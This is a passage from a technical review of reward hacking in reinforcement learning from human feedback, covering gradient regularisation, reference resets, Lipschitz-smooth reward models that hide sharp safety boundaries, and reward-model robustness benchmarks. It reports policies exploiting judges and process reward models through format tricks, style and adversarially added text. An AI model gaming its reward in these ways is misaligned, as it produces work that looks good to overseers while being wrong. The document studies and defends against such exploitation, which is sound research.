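The last step uses the argument for steep peaks given earlier: if the true reward has Lipschitz constant L, a proxy gap of K > Lδ between answers within δ of each other must be wrong. The proxy's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least:

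2 · (sigmoid(K) − sigmoid(Lδ))² · P

With K = 2 and Lδ = 0.5, the sigmoids are 0.881 and 0.622. If P = 0.1, the excess loss is at least 2 × 0.258² × 0.1, or about 0.013, which is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from random guessing. This lower bound can never exceed 0.5·P, however large the gap in proxy reward.

This result shows that a proxy with steep pairs is wrong, but a proxy without them can still be wrong in other ways. Removing steep pairs lowers the guaranteed minimum loss but does not necessarily lower the actual loss.

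The argument about flat weights also doesn't cover very narrow peaks, because their slopes change quickly, which makes beta large. With beta = 10 in the example, the last term of G alone is 4, which exceeds K/δ = 2, so the theorem gives no limit on P.

The other problem is the distance D. The published proof gives an upper bound on D, the furthest that a permitted change in the weights can move the mean answer, but the argument needs a lower bound that holds in every direction. Suppose the permitted changes can move the mean answer by 0.1 in one direction but only 0.001 in another. We then learn almost nothing from flatness about the reward in the second direction, because with q = 0.1 and D = 0.001 the slope limit is above 100.

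A language model also chooses tokens one at a time rather than drawing answers from a normal distribution, and there is no agreed way to measure distance between the resulting texts. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring distance in the network's hidden states, where similar meanings might lie close together. Even then, the reward for correct answers may not be continuous under any such distance. The theory is best read as motivation for the method, and the case for using it on language models rests on experiments.

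### Moving the reference policy

The first experiments used *reference resets*, an existing technique that Ackermann and colleagues interpret as an indirect form of gradient regularisation. Training penalises KL divergence from a reference policy, but every 200 updates the current policy replaces the reference, so the policy can move far from its starting point in stages.

The task was TL;DR, in which models summarise Reddit posts. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled the preference data and judged the final summaries against reference summaries. These were the win rates:

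| Policy | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models a lot and did nothing for the strongest. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, resetting the reference changed win rates by only −1.4 to +1.8 points. This small effect would be expected if resets help a policy avoid a reward model's sharp peaks, though Ackermann and colleagues offer this explanation only as speculation.

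A simpler explanation is that resets weaken the KL penalty. The optimal policy under a penalty of weight b is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/b). If each round uses the previous round's optimum as π_ref, the policy after k rounds is proportional to π₁·exp(k·r/b), where π₁ is the initial policy. In theory, five rounds with a weight of 0.3 therefore lead to the same policy as one long run with a weight of 0.06.

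The experiments don't fit this explanation. After 1,200 updates, the runs with these two weights had roughly equal proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Comparing gold rewards at equal proxy reward is the right test for exploitation, and by that test resets reduced it. No fixed KL weight matched the resets, and gradually lowering the weight helped less than resetting did.

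Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets beat the gradually weakened penalty because they keep the policy close to the good region it found in the previous round. Resets could do that whether or not the region is flat, so the test doesn't show that flatness was responsible for their advantage.

As the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters trained, they also tracked the gradient norm, the sharpness of the weights, and the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's current answers. They estimated sharpness as the largest drop in reward under 32 random changes to the weights. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, all three quantities fell. This pattern repeated in every cycle, which makes it better evidence than the single drift in the image experiments, but the quantities could have fallen simply because the policy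 had stopped changing.

### Replacing the KL penalty

The next experiments used explicit gradient regularisation without any KL penalty. The task was AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preferences for training the reward models and also judged the final answers against reference answers. The results therefore measure exploitation of the reward model, but not any gap between GPT-4.1 nano's preferences and people's. The win rates for Qwen 2.5 policies were:

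| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation did best at every size, but its lead over the KL penalty was under 2 points for the two smaller models. The researchers repeated the whole process twice more for the middle size, training a new reward model each time. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in all three runs, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. With the most accurate reward model, reference resets beat gradient regularisation, by 42.4% to 40.2%. This fits the idea that gradient regularisation is most useful when the reward model is weak, but three runs are too few to establish it.

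The benefit doesn't clearly extend to summarisation. Ackermann and colleagues left explicit regularisation out of their main comparison on that task. When they later tested its settings, using the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and one random seed, its best win rate was 58.4%. The same model had reached 62.2% with an ordinary KL penalty and 78.1% with resets. The runs may have differed in length or other settings, so the comparison isn't fair, but it weakens the claim that gradient regularisation can replace the KL penalty.

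The most dramatic results came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, a rule checked the final answer. In the other, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters saw the correct answer and scored the policy's solution from 1 to 5. Both versions also rewarded the required format. The table shows accuracy on test problems, which is the true reward:

| Training | Rule, 0.5 billion | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
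|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The larger policy's accuracy fell to 1.9% when it trained on the judge's scores without regularisation. The smaller policy, also trained without regularisation, exploited the judge by producing the surplus brackets and HTML tags described earlier. Gradient regularisation kept the judge's scores at a more reasonable level and produced much higher accuracy. A KL penalty also prevented the worst of the exploitation, and a better-chosen weight might narrow its gap with gradient regularisation. The researchers didn't tune the strength of either method for this task. The smaller policy's results are averaged over three random seeds.

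A better judge can also reduce exploitation. Ackermann and colleagues found that gradient regularisation with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge gave about the same accuracy as unregularised training with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The two runs took 84 and 88 minutes.

The gains with the rule are harder to explain as protection from a faulty reward, because a rule that compares final answers makes few mistakes. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to the balance of the rewards. A correct answer earned up to 2 points and the format checks up to 3, and the unregularised policy concentrated on the easier format points. With gradient regularisation, the policy followed the format slightly less well but solved more problems.

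They describe a similar effect on MATH, a harder set of problems, as hacking a rule-based reward. Without regularisation, accuracy on the hardest group of questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 updates, then fell to 14.3% by update 1,000. With regularisation, it rose to 15.4% and then to 16.2%. But a policy loses proxy reward when it gets worse at hard questions, so this looks more like unstable training than exploitation. If gradient regularisation stabilises training in general, that may also explain part of its advantage with reward models and judges.

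### What else makes a gradient small?

A small gradient norm can mean that the policy is on a flat region of the reward, but it can also mean that all its answers get about the same score. Take a policy that gives answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise, where one weight θ sets p = sigmoid(θ). If A scores Δ points more than B, the gradient is:

dJ/dθ = Δ · p(1 − p)

With Δ = 1 and p = 0.5, the gradient is 0.25. It falls to about 0.001 if the two scores are only 0.004 apart, or if they are still 1 apart but the policy gives A 99.9% of the time. In the second case, the policy has collapsed onto one answer, and the gradient is small whether or not that answer is good.

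Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved in general that the gradient norm for each prompt is at most a constant times s^(2/3), where s is the standard deviation of the rewards of the policy's answers. The constant depends on the answer's length and on how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights. If s falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100, even if every answer is poor. In three of the seven datasets they examined, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no spread in reward before training. They think language models are unlikely to collapse fully onto one answer, so a small s is more often caused by different answers getting nearly equal rewards.

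The jump in gradient norm that Ackermann and colleagues observed when hacking began may show only that the policy was adopting some new, higher-scoring behaviour. According to the formula, the gradient grows as a policy switches from B to A, peaks at p = 0.5, and then shrinks. The gradient norm also jumped after each reference reset, and those runs ended with better summaries. Once every answer exploits the judge equally well, the gradient becomes small again, so a low gradient norm late in training isn't reassuring.

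The fall in Bradley-Terry loss could mean that the reward model ranks answers better, or only that the policy's answers have become more alike. If two answers are identical, the reward model scores them equally and the loss is exactly log 2, or about 0.69. A reward model that is confidently wrong has a higher loss, so its loss would fall as the answers became more alike, even if it never learned to rank them. Reporting the reward model's accuracy on pairs with clearly different gold scores, together with the spread of rewards, would separate these explanations.

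Randomness can produce flatness too. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which rewarding a policy for staying random smoothed the training landscape. So a flat region might contain a collapsed policy or an unusually varied one, and we can't tell which from the gradient norm alone.

In a later experiment linking flatness with variety, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026, *Flat-RLVR*) added sharpness-aware minimisation to GRPO and trained models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Adding random noise to the weights raised the training loss by 0.06 for a policy trained this way and by 0.44 for an ordinary one. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 256 samples rose from 64.8% to 67.3%, while accuracy on a single attempt fell from 15.6% to 15.2%. Results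 for a Llama model and a larger Qwen model were similar. The intervals overlap, so the improvement is uncertain, but flatter weights didn't require a collapsed policy. The rewards came from checking final answers, so the experiment doesn't test whether flatness prevents exploitation.

### What the shortcut leaves out

The efficient version of gradient regularisation may not penalise the gradient norm at all in some cases. It computes g₂ at the perturbed weights but reuses answers from the unperturbed policy, so it doesn't account for how the perturbation would change the answers.

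The two-answer policy shows how much this can matter. Let p be the probability of A at the original weight and p₂ its probability at the perturbed weight. If we reuse the original answers and subtract the average reward, the expected gradient at the perturbed weight is:

Δ · p(1 − p) · [(1 − p₂) + p₂] = Δ · p(1 − p)

This equals the original gradient whatever p₂ is, so the difference g₂ − g₁ is zero and the method reduces to training without regularisation. In a real network, the outputs depend on the weights in a more complicated way, so the difference isn't zero, but it still omits the effect of the changed answers.

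That effect may be the main one. Kim, Lee and Yoon split a sharpness-aware update into the same two parts. In their analysis, the part that reduces sharpness comes from the change in the answers' probabilities, and the rest cancels under a common approximation of large networks.

Ackermann and colleagues tested two corrections on the summarisation task. One sampled new answers at the perturbed weights, and the other reweighted the old answers by how likely the perturbed policy was to give them. They tried four penalty strengths for each method. The best win rates were 53.0% with new answers, 54.6% with reweighting and 58.4% with the shortcut. The researchers suggest that new samples make the gradient noisier. They ran only one seed per setting, so the ranking could also be due to chance. Still, the versions closest to the theory did no better than the shortcut, which departs from it, so the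 method's success is weak evidence for the theory.

### Flat but wrong maxima

Gradient regularisation can lead a policy towards an error in the proxy reward if the error forms a broad, flat maximum. Ackermann and colleagues warn that in such cases it "could even cause reward hacking", and that watching the gradient norm during training could mislead the developer. They did not see this happen and say they know of no proxy reward with such maxima.

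The text-recognition reward for image generators appears to have a flat region, because it ignores everything but the text. A judge that always gives full marks to answers containing a certain phrase would create the same kind of flat region. A policy that always used the phrase would get the same reward for every answer, so its gradient would be zero.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* doubts that hacks are unusually sensitive to changes in the weights. Whether a strategy counts as a hack depends on what the designers wanted, which the proxy reward doesn't record, so there is no obvious reason for unwanted strategies to be more fragile than others. The steep-peak hypothesis offers a reason why some hacks would be fragile, but it doesn't cover a simple trick that works almost everywhere.

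In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied such tricks by training a very small transformer, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct product and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When one wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs. With triple the learning rate, the share ended 60 percentage points above its starting value. All the problems share the same weights, so when an answer is rejected on one problem, training makes it less likely on the others too. A wrong answer that is accepted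 on every problem is never corrected this way.

When each wrong answer in this model worked on only one problem, a KL penalty strong enough to hold the share of wrong answers at its original level cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. This is consistent with Ackermann and colleagues' claim that staying close to the initial policy can prevent useful learning. But Li and colleagues did not test gradient regularisation, which might fail to remove a wrong answer that works on every problem. Their model is small enough to compute the probability of every answer, so researchers could calculate the exact gradient penalty, without reusing old answers, and test whether it steers the policy away from that shared error.

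## Can a smooth reward model hide a sharp boundary in the true reward?

A smooth reward model can hide a sharp boundary in the true reward. If the true reward changes faster than the model's slope limit allows, the model must score some outputs near the change wrongly, and it can miss a narrow bad region almost entirely. Such boundaries are common. One wrong digit can invalidate a proof, and deleting "not" from a safety warning can make it dangerous. A dose can be acceptable at a strict limit and unacceptable just above it, and a robot at a ledge may be one small step from falling. The earlier error bounds and Ackermann and colleagues' theory behind gradient regularisation both require the true reward to have a finite Lipschitz constant, so they don't cover these cases.

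### How wide must the ramp be?

Suppose outputs are points on a line, and the true reward is +1 to the left of a boundary and −1 to the right. A proxy with Lipschitz constant L can't jump, so it can only fall from +1 to −1 over a distance of at least 2/L. With L = 4, that distance is at least 0.5.

Let v be the proxy's score at the boundary, somewhere between −1 and +1. Just to the left the proxy is too low by 1 − v, and just to the right it is too high by 1 + v. These errors add up to 2, so one of them is at least 1, however large L is.

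Moving left from the boundary, the proxy can rise by at most L per unit of distance, so the error lasts for a distance of at least (1 − v)/L. On a graph, it fills at least a triangle with area (1 − v)²/(2L). The same argument on the right gives (1 + v)²/(2L), so:

total error ≥ [(1 − v)² + (1 + v)²]/(2L) = (1 + v²)/L ≥ 1/L

The total is smallest when v = 0, which puts the boundary in the middle of the ramp. With L = 4, this minimum is 0.25. Putting the whole ramp on one side of the boundary doubles the total to 0.5.

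The same problem arises when the true reward is continuous but steep. If it falls by 2 over a distance w, the proxy can fall by at most L·w over the same distance, so the proxy's error at one end or the other is at least 1 − L·w/2. With L = 4 and w = 0.1, the error is at least 0.8.

### Caution on one side, violations on the other

The kind of mistake the policy makes depends on which side of the boundary the ramp lies. For a medicine with a strict limit of 10 mg and a proxy with L = 4 per mg, a ramp from 9.5 to 10 mg makes the proxy undervalue the highest permitted doses. A policy that maximises the proxy therefore stays at or below 9.5 mg, which is cautious but may leave some patients with too little medicine.

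If the ramp runs from 10 to 10.5 mg, a forbidden dose of 10.1 mg scores +0.6. Every dose up to 10 mg scores +1, so the ramp alone doesn't favour exceeding the limit. But exceeding it slightly lowers the score only a little, so a small benefit from a larger dose, or some randomness in the policy, can lead to a forbidden dose.

Starting the ramp early may not keep the policy safe if another part of the reward can rise faster than the slope limit lets the safety score fall. Suppose a robot should stay behind a line on the floor. Its learned safety score has L = 4 points per metre, and a separate task reward gives 5 points per metre for moving forward, up to 0.25 metres past the line. On the ramp, the safety score falls by 4 points per metre while the task reward rises by 5, so the policy crosses the line and stops 0.25 metres beyond it, wherever the ramp begins. Under the true safety score,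 crossing immediately lowers the reward by 2 points and the extra distance adds only 1.25, so the robot should stop at the line.

### A forbidden strip that nearly disappears

A narrow bad region with good outputs on both sides is harder to represent than a single boundary. Suppose a forbidden strip is 0.1 wide, the true reward is −1 inside it and +1 outside, and the proxy correctly gives +1 at both edges. No point in the strip is more than 0.05 from an edge, so with L = 4:

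proxy score in the strip ≥ 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8

The proxy overrates every output in the strip by at least 1.8 points. Entering the strip lowers the policy's proxy reward by at most 0.2 points instead of 2, so a side benefit of 0.3 points would make entering worthwhile. The proxy would need L = 40 to score the centre at −1 and both edges at +1.

The proxy could instead score the whole strip at −1, but it would then need a ramp 0.5 wide on each side and would undervalue safe outputs over a total distance of 1, ten times the width of the strip. If outputs are spread evenly, the total error is 1.0, compared with 0.2 for a proxy that scores the strip as if it were safe. The lowest possible total error is 0.18, for a proxy that scores 0.8 at the strip's edges and 0.6 at its centre.

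Training that minimises average error would therefore produce a proxy that recommends forbidden outputs. Ordinary testing may not catch this either. If test outputs are spread evenly over a range of length 10, only 1% fall in the strip, and a model that is wrong about all of them is still right about the other 99%.

### Averaging or taking the minimum

Now suppose the reward model knows exactly where the strip is, and an engineer smooths its scores afterwards, with either Gaussian averaging or the local minimum that Kim and Sim use. Kim and Sim present the two approaches as analogous, but they behave very differently at a boundary:

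| Position | Original score | Gaussian average, σ = 0.1 | Local minimum, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the strip | −1 | +0.23 | −1 |
| Just outside the strip | +1 | +0.32 | −1 |
| 0.15 outside the strip | +1 | +0.88 | +1 |

At the centre, a random shift with σ = 0.1 stays inside the strip with probability 0.383, so the average is 1 − 2 × 0.383 = +0.23. The centre still has the lowest score, but a developer who rejected every output with a negative score would now accept it.

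The local minimum keeps the score of −1 and widens the strip from 0.1 to 0.3. It accepts no forbidden outputs but rejects some safe ones, which is usually the better mistake when safety is at stake. But it only moves the jumps outwards, so the result still has no Lipschitz constant.

The local minimum does badly when good outputs are rare. Many mathematics problems have one correct answer surrounded by wrong ones. If the good region is only 0.1 wide, a local minimum with radius 0.1 removes it, and every output scores −1. Gaussian averaging lowers the score at the centre of that region to −0.23, but this is still the highest score.

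These figures assume an exact search for the lowest score. Kim and Sim's one-step shortcut would fail on a flat stretch beside the strip, where the gradient is zero. Neither method helps if the reward model never learned about the strip.

### Models that ignore changes that matter

Researchers who study image classifiers call this kind of failure *excessive invariance*. It produces *invariance-based* adversarial examples, in which a change to the image alters the correct answer but not the classifier's output. This is the opposite of what happens in an ordinary adversarial example.

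Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, using a network that can run backwards from its internal values to an image. They combined the values that determine the class scores from one image with all the remaining values from another. The resulting image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. They also used a search to produce the same effect in a standard network. Neither classifier had been made smooth. They attribute the effect to the usual training loss, which encourages a network to use enough clues to predict the label but does not encourage it to use the rest.

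A smoothness requirement can make the problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that always returns the same answer. No small change to the input can fool it, but its answer also stays the same when the input changes in ways that matter. The paper concludes that researchers should measure accuracy, sensitivity to irrelevant changes and invariance to relevant ones together.

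The clearest experiment used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, edited 50 digits by hand, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit. The researchers then tested a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to give the correct original label on at least 87% of test images after any change of this size. Although the guarantee held, the classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-edited images, because the original label was often no longer correct.

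Training classifiers to be more robust also made them agree less with people on such images. When edits of at most 0.3 per pixel changed the human label, an ordinary classifier matched the new label 33% of the time, while one trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 never matched it.

These classifiers had to give the same answer throughout a neighbourhood, which is stricter than a slope limit because a Lipschitz reward can still change a little with each small edit. The experiment applies most directly to a reward model whose slope limit is tight compared with the distance to the nearest real boundary.

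### If the classes are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that accuracy and smoothness need not conflict. Suppose every good example is at least 2r from every bad one. They use the function:

f(x) = (distance to the nearest bad example − distance to the nearest good example)/(2r)

The smooth reward model is at least +1 on good examples and at most −1 on bad ones, and its slope never exceeds 1/r. With L = 1/r, the reward needs a distance of at least 2/L = 2r to rise from −1 to +1, which just fits in the empty gap between the classes.

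Yang and colleagues found gaps between classes in four image datasets, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images. In MNIST, the closest two training images of different digits differ by 0.737 in at least one pixel. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the closest two from different classes differ by 0.212. Methods that make classifiers robust usually reduce accuracy, but Yang and colleagues attribute this to the training methods, including poor generalisation, rather than to a conflict inherent in the task.

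The reply holds only if no real inputs fall inside the gap. By their theorem, a gap of 0.737 allows a classifier that labels every MNIST training image correctly and keeps that label under any change of up to about 0.37 per pixel. But when Tramèr and colleagues edited images by hand, changing each pixel by at most 0.3, people saw a different digit in 26% of them. Such a classifier, if trained on the original images, would get those edited images wrong because it would keep the original labels. The dataset has a gap because nobody happened to write digits that fall inside it.

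Training pushes a policy towards any output that scores well, including outputs that no dataset contains, so its outputs can fall in the gap that this argument relies on. Text often has no useful gap, because a correct sum and a wrong one can differ by a single edit.

### If only the sign matters

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, make the stronger claim that a slope limit doesn't restrict where a classifier's boundary can go. This is because dividing the outputs of any network with Lipschitz constant L by L makes the constant 1 and leaves every input's label unchanged. They trained constrained networks to follow a snowflake-shaped boundary, and to memorise random labels for CIFAR-100, another photograph dataset, with 99.96% accuracy.

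The limit restricts the margin, the size of the score. If a network gives 0 at the boundary and has Lipschitz constant L, its score for an input at distance d from the boundary must lie between −L·d and L·d. With L = 4, the lowest possible score in the forbidden strip is −0.2, at the centre, and a safe output 0.05 outside the strip can score at most +0.2. These two scores have the right signs, but they differ by 0.4 instead of 2.

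Best-of-n sampling needs only the order of the scores, so it could use this proxy to avoid the strip. In other settings the size matters:

- **Several rewards added together.** A task bonus of 0.5 for entering the strip outweighs a difference of 0.4.
- **A KL penalty.** A smaller difference gives the policy less reason to move away from a reference policy that often produces forbidden outputs.
- **Preference training.** The smaller difference predicts that people prefer the safe output only 60% of the time, instead of 88%.

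Béthune and colleagues accept that the constraint makes networks less expressive when they must predict a quantity, as reward models do. They also show that constrained classifiers become more accurate if training multiplies the scores by a larger constant inside the loss. This is harmless for a classifier, but using the multiplied scores as rewards is the same as raising L, so it allows the steeper slopes that the constraint ruled out.

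### Do current reward models notice subtle errors?

Recent tests have found reward models that are too sensitive to irrelevant changes or that miss important ones. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested 26 reward models on altered prompts and answers, and 21 failed to stay reliable. Changing the style of the answers reduced reliability more than changing the prompts.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of failure in *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. Some of their edits, such as rewording or adding redundant text, kept the reasoning intact, and others broke it. Most of the harmless edits changed the scores of two publicly released models by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

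The results for broken reasoning were much worse. When the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, a Skywork model typically lowered the solution's score by about 0.8, but a Qwen model hardly changed it. When they inserted false assumptions, the Qwen model cut many scores by a full point and left many others almost unchanged, while the Skywork model's penalties were weaker overall. Tests with only harmless edits would have made both models look robust.

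Tiwari and colleagues then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition problems, with process reward models as the only reward. The policies reached average rewards above 0.9, while fewer than 4% of their answers were correct. The researchers attribute 43% of the gain in reward to style. The low accuracy alone is weak evidence of exploitation, because the problems were probably too hard for a model this small under any reward. But the high rewards for almost entirely wrong answers show that the policies exploited the reward models.

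They also searched for added text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. In a small Skywork model, the best additions raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and they lay in wide regions where nearby additions also scored well. A limit on slope is a poor defence against such peaks. The search barely raised the larger Skywork model's scores, and the Qwen model's scores fell.

### The price of ignoring paraphrases

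The most direct evidence of a trade-off in text comes from *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), which applied 28 changes, including paraphrases, typing errors and new formatting, that should not alter which of two answers is better. Even leading reward models were fragile, and swapping the answer formats in mathematics problems lowered one model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. This is a smoothness constraint that applies only to changes in wording. Its effect on accuracy was:

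| Type of comparison | Original text, ordinary | Original text, with penalty | Altered text, ordinary | Altered text, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty improved accuracy on altered text in three of the four groups, but lowered accuracy on the original text in all four. In the safety group, the penalised model was less accurate on both versions of the text. The loss of accuracy caused by alterations shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points only because accuracy fell more on the original text than on the altered text, so the smaller loss is not evidence of better robustness.

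Excessive invariance would explain the lower accuracy on the original text, but the drop doesn't prove it. Adding paraphrases to the training data without the penalty also cut safety accuracy, to 79.8%, so some paraphrases may have changed details that mattered. The penalty can still be worth using despite the lower accuracy, since policies that used the penalised reward model won up to 59% of comparisons with those that used the ordinary one.

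### Can a better distance solve the problem?

A slope limit would do no harm under an ideal measure of distance, which would place a correct proof far from the same proof with one wrong digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as the original task. They call a distance *aligned* if every input is closer to all inputs with the same correct label than to any input with a different one. This is as hard as the original task because anyone with an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class could label every other input correctly by copying the label of the nearest example.

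An imperfect distance can still help, and engineers can build a known boundary into it. Suppose they give the reward model an extra input that is 0 for safe outputs and 0.5 for unsafe ones. Two outputs on opposite sides of the boundary are then at least 0.5 apart, so a Lipschitz constant of L = 4 allows the score to fall by 2 points at the boundary. The model remains smooth everywhere else. This works only if software can tell which side an output is on.

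### Relaxing the limit near boundaries

Another remedy is to limit the reward model's slope only where the true reward is unlikely to change suddenly. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that two close training examples from different classes force a large Lipschitz constant on any classifier that gets both right. It proposes a criterion that applies only within a chosen distance of each training example. A classifier that jumps halfway between two examples has no Lipschitz constant, but it can satisfy this criterion perfectly.

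If an engineer copied the GAN method and penalised a reward model's gradient at points on lines between preferred and rejected answers, many of those lines would cross the boundary the model is supposed to learn. Penalising the gradient only within a small radius of each answer would avoid this, as long as the radius is less than half the distance between the two answers in the pair.

Preference data reveal only some of the boundaries, so the penalty may flatten a real boundary that is missing from the data. In regions where the penalty doesn't apply, the model may have false peaks as well as real boundaries, and policy optimization can find those peaks.

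### Putting a check beside the smooth score

When software can detect a violation, leaving the boundary out of the smooth reward model is safer. The model scores qualities that vary gradually, such as clarity, and a separate check detects violations. For example, a calculator can verify a sum, a program can run tests on code, and a dosing system can refuse any dose above the limit.

If the smooth score runs from 0 to 10, a penalty of 11 for failing the check puts every failing output below every passing one. But training maximises the policy's average reward, and if the policy fails 1% of the time, the penalty lowers that average by only 0.11 points. If failing that often raises the average smooth score by 0.2, training will favour it. Developers who can't accept a 1% failure rate need a larger penalty, a direct limit on the rate, or software that blocks failing outputs.

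The check adds a jump to the combined reward. This is usually no problem for reinforcement learning from scores, because the policy's randomness averages over the jump, as in the earlier threshold example. But a pass-or-fail check gives no direction to image generators that train on the reward's gradient, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump.

Many boundaries, including most changes of meaning caused by a negation, have no reliable check, so the reward model has to learn them from examples. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains a reward model on edited answers. The model learns to prefer the better version when an edit changes a quality that should affect the score, and to treat the two versions as equal when an edit changes only irrelevant features. Unlike a slope limit, this training separates changes that should matter from those that shouldn't, though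 only for the kinds of edits in the training data.

### A test with paired edits

The same pairing can show whether a smoothness constraint has hidden a boundary:

1. Choose a varied set of answers, including some from late in policy training.
2. Make two edits to each answer, one that keeps its meaning and quality and one that introduces an error. Match them for length, position and number of changed words.
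3. Ask people, without telling them which edit is which, to confirm that the first is harmless and the second is not.
4. Score all three versions with the constrained and unconstrained reward models.
5. For each answer, record whether the harmful edit lowered the score more than the harmless one did.

The share of answers that pass step 5 doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, and guessing would give 50%. The average changes are also useful. Suppose four reward models gave these invented results:

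| Reward model | Change after a harmless edit | Drop after a harmful edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.8 | 1.6 | Large irrelevant changes |
| Constraint A | 0.2 | 0.4 | All scores shrank, with no better discrimination |
| Constraint B | 0.2 | 1.5 | Less noise, and the boundary is intact |
| Constraint C | 0.1 | 0.1 | The boundary is hidden |

A test with harmless edits alone would rank constraint C first.

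Existing benchmarks cover parts of this test. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) inserts one false or harmful passage at a random place in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and puts a harmless passage at the same place in the better answer, so a reward model can't pass just by detecting added text. RM-Bench, which *RightDiff* (2026) uses for evaluation, tests whether reward models miss subtle differences in content or favour a polished style.

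Artificial errors can make the test too easy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared factual errors that language models made naturally with errors they were told to make, and the natural ones were harder for reward models to detect. The harmful edits should therefore include natural errors, each paired with a minimal correction. The corrections also test whether the score rises when it should.
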